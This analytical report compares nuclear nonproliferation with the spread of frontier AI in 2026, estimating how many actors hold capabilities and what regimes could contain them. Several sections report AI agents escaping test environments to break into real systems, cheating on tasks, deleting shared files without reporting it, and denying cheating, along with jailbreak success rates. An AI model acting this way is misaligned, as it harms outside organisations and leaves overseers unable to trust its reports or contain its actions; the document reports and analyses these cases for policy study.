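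Iran is the most urgent case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further strikes in the war that began in February 2026. But Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for.

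The IAEA also doesn't know exactly where a fourth Iranian plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in Iran about its nuclear policy.

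The attacks probably delayed any Iranian bomb, but they also deprived the nonproliferation regime of much of its knowledge of Iran's programme, and they may have given Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb. Waltz had warned that a state which attacks a rival's nuclear programme must be ready to strike again or occupy the country. Sagan's first condition for stable deterrence is that nobody attacks a state on its way to the bomb. The attacks violated that condition, though elected governments rather than overeager generals made the decision.

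India and Pakistan offer evidence for both sides too. When they fought briefly in May 2025, India struck Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, and strikes like these could set off a nuclear war by mistake. Yet SIPRI notes that both countries took steps to avoid escalation, as Waltz would have predicted. Cimbala (2017) argues in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that theories of rational deterrence leave out important parts of the problem when there are several regional nuclear rivalries.

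### What carries over to AI

Training a frontier model resembles making fissile material in some ways. It requires large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. The chips fill big buildings that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that a regime can survive the spread of knowledge as long as it controls a scarce physical input like this. The Khan network shows that one insider or supplier can undo such controls for several countries at once.

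The comparison no longer holds once a model exists. A country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the fissile material, and each bomb uses some of it up. Somebody who steals a model's weights, its trained parameters, has the finished product and can copy it with almost no effort. They still need computers to run it, but far fewer than it took to train. The theft could also be over within hours or days, so inspectors would have no ten-year programme to discover.

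Proliferation of AI models is also hard to reverse because they can be copied. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA could compare the remaining uranium with the plants' production records. Even Iran's missing uranium is a limited quantity with a physical location. But a developer that promises to delete a model can't prove that no copy survives.

Computing power is also harder to police because so much of its use is harmless. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but power stations mostly run on uranium far below weapons grade, and an inspector can measure the difference. The same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one, and an inspector can't tell which by examining them. Strict limits on chips would therefore cost the civilian economy far more than limits on highly enriched uranium do, and the commercial pressure that Kennedy described would be stronger.

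Finally, the nuclear treaty is an agreement among states, and only states have built the bomb, whereas companies build most frontier AI. A treaty could still apply to them, because a government can license and inspect the companies on its territory. But a security guarantee, which gives a country a reason to do without a bomb, gives a company no reason to give up its main product.

Waltz's case for a gradual spread also doesn't transfer easily to AI. It relies on governments that know who would retaliate and have a country to lose. Retaliation can't deter an accident, and it is a weak threat against someone who expects to remain anonymous or doesn't mind dying. If AI gives such people the means to cause a catastrophe, each additional capable actor increases the danger without producing the caution Waltz hoped for.

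## Frontier AI in 2026: how many can build it and how fast it spreads

Ten states have built nuclear weapons in eighty-one years. Only about five companies train the most capable AI models, but within months of a major advance, anyone can usually download a model that is roughly as good. The number of actors with a given AI capability therefore depends on what the capability is and how long ago someone first reached it.

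### From five developers to a billion users

*Leading AI companies*, by the research group Epoch AI, attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names the five largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

Other companies train models that are a few months behind the leaders, and many of them publish the weights. They include Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Amazon and Nvidia in the United States. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, the top four models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Some of these companies have far less money than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic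 earn from AI.

Nobody has counted the people who can modify an open-weight model. SemiAnalysis reports that one company hosting open models processes over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, but this measures only how much people use the models.

| Level | Rough number in 2026 | What a newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 5 | Billions of dollars a year for computing |
| Developers a few months behind | 5 to 10 | A large cluster of chips and a skilled team |
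| People and organisations able to modify an open-weight model | Unknown, probably many thousands | Technical skill and rented or owned hardware |
| Users | More than a billion | An internet connection |

Someone with the skill to modify an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, while an ordinary user has to get past them. But some open models have so few safeguards that this skill hardly matters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them.

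The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported more mixed results. It found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but that it may resist manipulation better than other Chinese open models.

### Counting models by training compute

Another way to count is by the computing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. The 33 models came from twelve developers, including the oil company Aramco, France's Mistral and China's Huawei.

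Far fewer models had passed 10^26 FLOP by then. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI projects that, if trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with the number nearly doubling each year.

Developers averaged just under three models each in mid-2025. At that ratio, 30 models would mean about eleven developers, and 200 would mean about seventy-three. Under the assumptions of this report's first table, that increase would raise the required stopping rate from 91 to 98.6 per cent. The true number of developers is probably lower, because established developers now release new models so often.

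Such counts are also uncertain. Many companies don't disclose how much computing power they used, so Epoch AI sometimes infers it from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A more basic problem is that training methods keep improving, so developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. The number of developers with a given capability therefore grows faster than the number above a fixed threshold of computing power.

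### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models determines how long a new capability stays with a few companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI does something similar with its own index, and Mozilla compares the length of the tasks models can complete.

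Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* measures the lag in hacking ability, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, American open models only (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
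| General ability (Epoch AI) | Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The best open model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day each day, and will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open model or Moonshot improves this one. A single figure for the lag can therefore mislead readers who don't know how recent the last open release was.

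The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are secret. One likely explanation is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. If so, the shorter estimates make open models look more capable than they are.

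It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. In hacking, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. In general ability, though, Raschka finds that the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

In June 2026, Dborin extended a trend line in *Prediction* and found that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin also averaged 18 benchmarks and found a steady lag of just under five months. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the failure of Dborin's extrapolation is a reason not to rely on this.

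All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

### Why access widens while the leaders pull ahead

Better chips and training methods make an AI capability cheaper to develop, so it spreads to more developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) calls this the access effect. The same improvements also let each developer achieve more with the money it has (the performance effect), so those who spend the most still tend to reach new capabilities first.

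Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls to a third each year. After three years it would cost $37 million, and after five years about $4 million, which thousands of organisations could pay. A leader that spent $1 billion every year would get three times as much effective computing power each year as the year before. If it also quadrupled its spending, it would get twelve times as much.

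Both effects are visible in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, while the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)).

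This growth helps keep the number of frontier developers small. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, for example, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Open-weight models widen access much faster than falling training costs alone would, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever observed. If open models lag by four to seven months, anyone will be able to download an equivalent between August and November. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat these jumps, but if one does, the number of capable actors will go from two to many thousands almost immediately.

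A single willing developer is enough for an open release, as in the unilateralist's curse, and the willing developers change over time. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the key open releases of 2023 to Meta and Mistral, and those from January to July 2026 to Z.ai and Moonshot. Amazon published its Ergo model on 1 December. A regime that persuaded one of these companies to stop releasing open models would gain little unless the others stopped too.

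Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five frontier developers used about 35 to 50 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, recommendation systems and other uses, and some of it could run open models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

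Open models can be very cheap to run, too. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the other two, so the comparison is not quite fair. But on simpler tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

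### Signs of how careful developers are

The share of actors that are dangerous is harder to measure than the number of actors. Most of the evidence on recklessness is about how AI models behave in tests, which depends partly on how carefully the company trained the model and partly on how carefully the testers ran the test.

Several tests went wrong in 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

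Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. At least four of the five frontier developers had such an incident in 2026.

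Outside testers had similar problems. Agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). They attacked "real people and organizations" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). In October, agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but did not access private data.

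A regime that inspected only the five developers would miss mistakes by the outside organisations that test their models. So the actors whose care matters outnumber those who can train a frontier model.

These incidents are evidence of poor containment, but they don't show how many developers are reckless. The public knows about them largely because companies and testers investigated and disclosed them, and a company that never looked would have nothing to report. The incidents also happened within a few months of one another and had similar causes, so the companies may have shared a blind spot about testing agents that can hack, which they could correct together.

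OpenAI provided some evidence of care in September. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. At least one developer will therefore drop a release on safety grounds when the delay is about a month. The racing models raise the harder question of whether it would accept a year's delay with a rival close behind.

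### What cheating rates measure

The security company Gray Swan has published one of the few independent comparisons of models from different developers. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up storage space shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

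| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates describe models, so they do not show what share of companies is dangerous. Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. The tasks are also ordinary ones, and most of the cheating could not have caused a catastrophe. But even a low rate can produce many incidents. A company that used GPT-6.2 Astra for 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about 80 cases of cheating a day.

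Still, the cheating rates are relevant to how careful developers are, because they show that much less cheating is technically possible. A company that releases a model with a high rate has either not learned how to reduce it or not made that a priority. InternetUA also reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, and that Anthropic research in August found that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If open models do cheat more, the models that spread furthest are also among the least reliable.

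Other tests give very different figures. All five frontier models that AISI tested for cheating on hacking tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37.1 per cent of the apparent successes on a set of hacking tasks involved cheating, whereas an earlier government audit of similar tasks found it in only 0.3 per cent of the records. Explicit instructions and warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but the strictest warning made it worse in four models. Cheating rates evidently depend a great deal on the tasks, the instructions and how closely somebody examines the results.

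Gray Swan's tests of safeguards better reflect the danger from malicious users. A single attempt to get forbidden help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made a hundred with GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The provider of a closed model can notice a user who keeps trying and close the account, but nobody can do this when someone runs an open model at home.

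But people differ greatly in their ability to get past safeguards. Gray Swan also invites the public to attack models. It reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and that only 1,179 of those people succeeded even once. A successful attempt only means that a model gave a forbidden answer, which may not be correct or complete enough to help anyone make a weapon.

### Hacking in the autumn of 2026

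Hacking is the clearest case of a dangerous AI capability that has already reached many people. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Restricting open models alone would not have kept the capability from every attacker.

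Japan's figures suggest how fast such a change can happen. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, 2026). Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the rise could come from a few groups each attacking many more targets rather than from a large number of new attackers.

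AI also helps people find software flaws that attackers can exploit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the number of flaws researchers disclosed jumped after Claude Mythos arrived. The count of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws.

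If the number of recorded flaws doubles while the percentage that attackers exploit stays steady, the number they exploit also doubles, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. But defenders find many of the new flaws and can fix them before anyone exploits them. If attackers had gained much more from AI than defenders, the percentage would probably have risen.

### Why there has been harm but no catastrophe

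There are many capable hackers but there has been no catastrophe, so some factor in the formula must be small. A very low chance that a successful attack leads to catastrophe explains this better than the stopping rate alone, because thousands of attacks succeed. Most break-ins affect one organisation, which can usually restore its systems, and most criminals presumably want money rather than mass destruction. In this situation, only an accumulation of attacks, or an exceptionally damaging one, would be catastrophic.

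A low chance of catastrophe per attack gives less protection as attacks multiply. If each successful break-in had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a catastrophe, ten thousand break-ins a year would carry an annual risk of about 1 per cent. If the number of break-ins rose eightfold, as Japan's daily reports did, the risk would be about 7.7 per cent.

Defenders have also had some advantages. The National Cyber Security Centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the ones it had seen. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers have an open equivalent. The Next Web notes that defenders also use open models.

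That advantage lasts only if defenders act within the lag, so a six-month lag does not protect an organisation that takes a year to update its software. In an October test, Epoch AI used the open model GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

The available models may also be unable to carry out the most damaging attacks. An attack on AISI's simulated company network required 32 steps, and GLM-5.2 stalled after getting as far as Opus 4.5 had. A well-protected real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. GLM-5.2's result fits Sandberg and Nelson's model, in which weak attackers rarely complete an attack that requires many difficult steps. When GLM-5.2 appeared, CAISI judged it probably the most capable open model for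 hacking, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If open models close that gap, the difficulty of long attacks will protect fewer targets.

The good record is also short. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack had been 50 per cent, the chance of having none from September to the end of November would have been 84 per cent.

Biology might not offer the same protection, because a contagious pathogen can spread by itself after a single release and nobody can distribute a vaccine as easily as a software update. The novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gained little or nothing from the models of mid-2025, but attackers now have better ones. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, was only a few months behind the 2026 models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and hacking tasks.

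## What each number of actors demands of an AI regime

A regime designed for five frontier developers would fail with a billion users. The table compares four groups of capable actors under the same limit as before, a yearly risk of about 1 per cent, or 0.01 expected catastrophes a year. The figures for r × a, the yearly chance that an average actor causes a catastrophe if nobody interferes, are illustrative, not estimates.

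| Capable actors | r × a | Expected catastrophes a year with no regime | Required stopping rate | Actors that an otherwise perfect regime could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 developers | 1% | 0.05 | 80% | 1 |
| 100 organisations | 1% | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10,000 groups | 0.1% | 10 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 100 million users | 1 in a million | 100 | 99.99% | 10,000 |

The required stopping rate depends on N × r × a, so a larger group doesn't always require a stricter regime. A million users with a one-in-a-million chance each would require the same 99 per cent stopping rate as the hundred organisations. The hundred million users would require no regime if each had only a one-in-ten-billion chance.

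The last column shows how many actors a regime could ignore if it stopped every attempt by everyone else. This number depends only on r × a. One developer with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe uses up all the risk the regime allows, whether there are four other developers or ninety-nine.

The figures are least reliable for the large groups. Righetti collected estimates of how many people would try to cause an epidemic, and they differ by a factor of five million. For the hundred million users, the required rate would rise to 99.999 per cent if r × a were ten times higher and fall to 99.9 per cent if it were ten times lower. A government that knows only how many people have a capability therefore can't tell how strict it needs to be.

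### If latecomers are less careful

The figures in the table hold only if the hundredth organisation is as careful as the fifth. Suppose instead that five developers have an r × a of 1 per cent and the ninety-five who join them have a different value.

| r × a of the 95 newcomers | Expected catastrophes a year with no regime | Required stopping rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 0.53 | 98.1% |
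| 1% | 1 | 99% |
| 2% | 1.95 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 9.55 | 99.9% |

Even if newcomers are twice as careful as the first five actors, they raise the required rate from 80 to 98.1 per cent. The rate stays at 80 per cent only if they add no danger.

Newcomers may also make existing developers less careful, as in some of the racing models. If r × a rises in proportion to the number of developers, it would be 2 per cent for each of ten developers, and the required stopping rate would be 95 per cent instead of 90. With a hundred developers, r × a would be 20 per cent each and the required rate 99.95 per cent. Doubling the number of developers then cuts the permitted leakage to a quarter instead of a half.

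There is little direct evidence on whether latecomers to AI are less careful. In Domingos and Han's experiment, people who fell behind took more risks. SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model some months behind the leaders, refused none of the dangerous requests it was given. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) summarises a paper in which Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is driving developers to cut corners, but that would apply to leaders too. A model from SpaceXAI, one of the five frontier developers, cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs.

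Latecomers can also copy safety methods that the leaders had to invent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that published methods and competition for staff can produce a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. His company benefits from this argument. It also applies best to companies that compete for the same people, since criminals with a downloaded model have no such reason to improve.

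A few very dangerous actors can also account for most of the average risk. Suppose ten of the hundred organisations have an r × a of 9.1 per cent and the other ninety have 0.1 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the ten cause 91 per cent of the risk. A regime that could identify those ten and deny them the capability would need to stop only 89 per cent of the remaining attempts, so inspections that reveal who is careless may be more useful than rules that are equally strict for everybody.

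### A few developers

A regime covering five developers needs a stopping rate of 80 per cent, which fairly mediocre checks could achieve. If three checks fail independently, each has to catch only 42 per cent of dangerous projects. For the hundred million users, each would have to catch more than 95 per cent. But if all three checks rely on the same test, a dangerous model that wrongly passes the test will pass all three.

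The United States improvised a check of this kind in 2026. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the government had cleared the model for a broad launch.

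The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order has become one in practice, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

These events show that the government can stop an American company within days. They are weaker evidence that it would stop the right models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the 12 June decision arbitrary. A report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision, and the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. The government also acted after the release, which can still work if a model runs on the company's own computers, but would be too late if anyone could already have downloaded the weights.

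The framework was still secret in October. Conner lists basic open questions, including which models it covers and whether a participating company may still share its models with other governments. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give early access to one political party and not the other. It accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review. These safeguards also matter for the stopping rate, because officials who block models for political reasons may also let a dangerous one through for political reasons.

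Amodei's plan of November 2026 would also cover the period before release. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says that developers would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. The government could block training and internal use as well as release. This matters because a model that escapes during testing can do harm before anyone has applied to release it.

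Outside evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. This is feasible with five companies, since ten evaluators at each would mean fifty people. The same arrangement for 10,000 groups would need 100,000 evaluators, and the groups might not let them in.

The last two parts of the plan concern speed. Amodei wants limits on how fast AI advances across the industry, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period on its own and has put off training its next model from November to January. It is hard to know whether Anthropic would wait longer if its rivals had to, but judging by the racing models, a company can probably accept more delay under a common rule.

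Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, since "all it takes is the defection of one company". The first table supports this. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the White House accord on superintelligence is also voluntary and relies partly on oversight by company boards. If four of five equally dangerous developers follow such an agreement and it stops 90 per cent of their dangerous projects, the overall stopping rate is 72 per cent, below the required 80. If the fifth developer is instead five times as dangerous as each of the others, and ignores the agreement because it is reckless, the rate is only 40 per cent.

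An American law would also not apply to developers in China. Amodei would combine it with measures to keep the number of frontier developers small. The United States would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese developers from renting American data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. The government's present framework does much less. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it leaves open models alone and depends on developers' cooperation, which labs in rival countries have little reason to offer.

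### States and large organisations

If a hundred organisations each make an attempt and the regime can tolerate only one success, it has to stop 99 per cent of them. The organisations would be spread over many countries, so no national law could reach them all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It estimates that if China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

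One response treats states differently from everyone else. Rival superpowers would deter one another and try to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. A state that tried to dominate AI alone would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres. Supporters call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

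This kind of deterrence suits a world in which a few states have large data centres that rivals can find and reach, but it would do little to restrain a hundred organisations with smaller ones. It also lets any state attack on its own judgement, so the most alarmed state decides whether an attack happens. Under the assumptions used earlier for the unilateralist's curse, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of five states would wrongly attack a beneficial project, and such an attack could start a war.

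Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead propose a treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are low, since GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computing power as the treaty would allow, and DeepSeek-R1 about four times as much. People could keep using existing models.

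To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than sixteen H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would take about two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have a long time to discover it.

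This treaty bars everyone from training a larger model, so it doesn't depend on telling careful developers from reckless ones. Its stopping rate depends on how many chips inspectors miss. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. If there were 20 million advanced chips in the world, a coalition that found 99.9 per cent of them would still miss 20,000. These would be of limited use if scattered in small groups, but a state with all of them in one secret data centre could train a frontier model.

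Better algorithms would steadily weaken the limits. The computing power needed for a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. To keep the same control over capabilities, inspectors who now track clusters of sixteen chips would have to track clusters of about five after one year, about two after two years, and single chips before the end of the third year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing power as two years of ordinary progress.

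The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because AI would keep improving through better algorithms if only computing power were limited. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. But finding 99 per cent of the relevant work among tens of thousands of people is much harder than counting data centres, because research can take place on a laptop or in a conversation.

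A limit on training compute has other gaps. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that a developer can keep a run just below the threshold, and that further training after the main run can add abilities with very little computing power. It recommends using such thresholds to decide which models to examine, along with tests for dangerous abilities and checks on later changes. That approach would help regulate development, but it fits less well with a treaty that must stop a dangerous model before it exists, because there would be no model to test.

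The treaty would also leave existing chips in place, so a government that openly broke it could build a dangerous model quickly. The coalition would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and would disrupt the project if necessary. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of current AI.

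Some critics fear that such an agreement would enable authoritarian rule, because governments would monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but consider it smaller than the alternative, in which perhaps one to ten people control the first superintelligence. They suggest multilateral control and narrow powers as safeguards. Their answer assumes that superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, the world would accept monitoring long before it faced the concentration of power that monitoring is meant to prevent.

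Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and propose to build up to it in stages. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained a draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, which borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Thousands of groups and millions of users

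Limits on training can't remove a capability that people already have. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would be more invasive. With 10,000 groups, governments would have to choose between keeping the weights from them, limiting the chips they can run a model on, and monitoring what they do.

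Controls on weights work best before the weights are published. Suppose that ten developers each have a model that would give the 10,000 groups in the first table their capability. If any developer publishes its model, the expected number of catastrophes rises to ten a year. To keep the chance of publication below 1 per cent a year, each developer's chance of publishing the weights or having them stolen must be no more than about 0.1 per cent a year. Even at 1 per cent a year, the chance that the weights will be public within ten years is 9.6 per cent. Controls on weights may therefore be much more reliable for delaying the spread of a capability by a few years than for preventing it permanently.

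American law makes even the delay difficult. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Export controls are another possibility, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once a model has been published, they work only if applied at the right chokepoints.

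Controlling chips is a poor way to restrict small groups, because some models run on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. The universal surveillance Bostrom describes would monitor people instead of machines, but it has the dangers discussed earlier.

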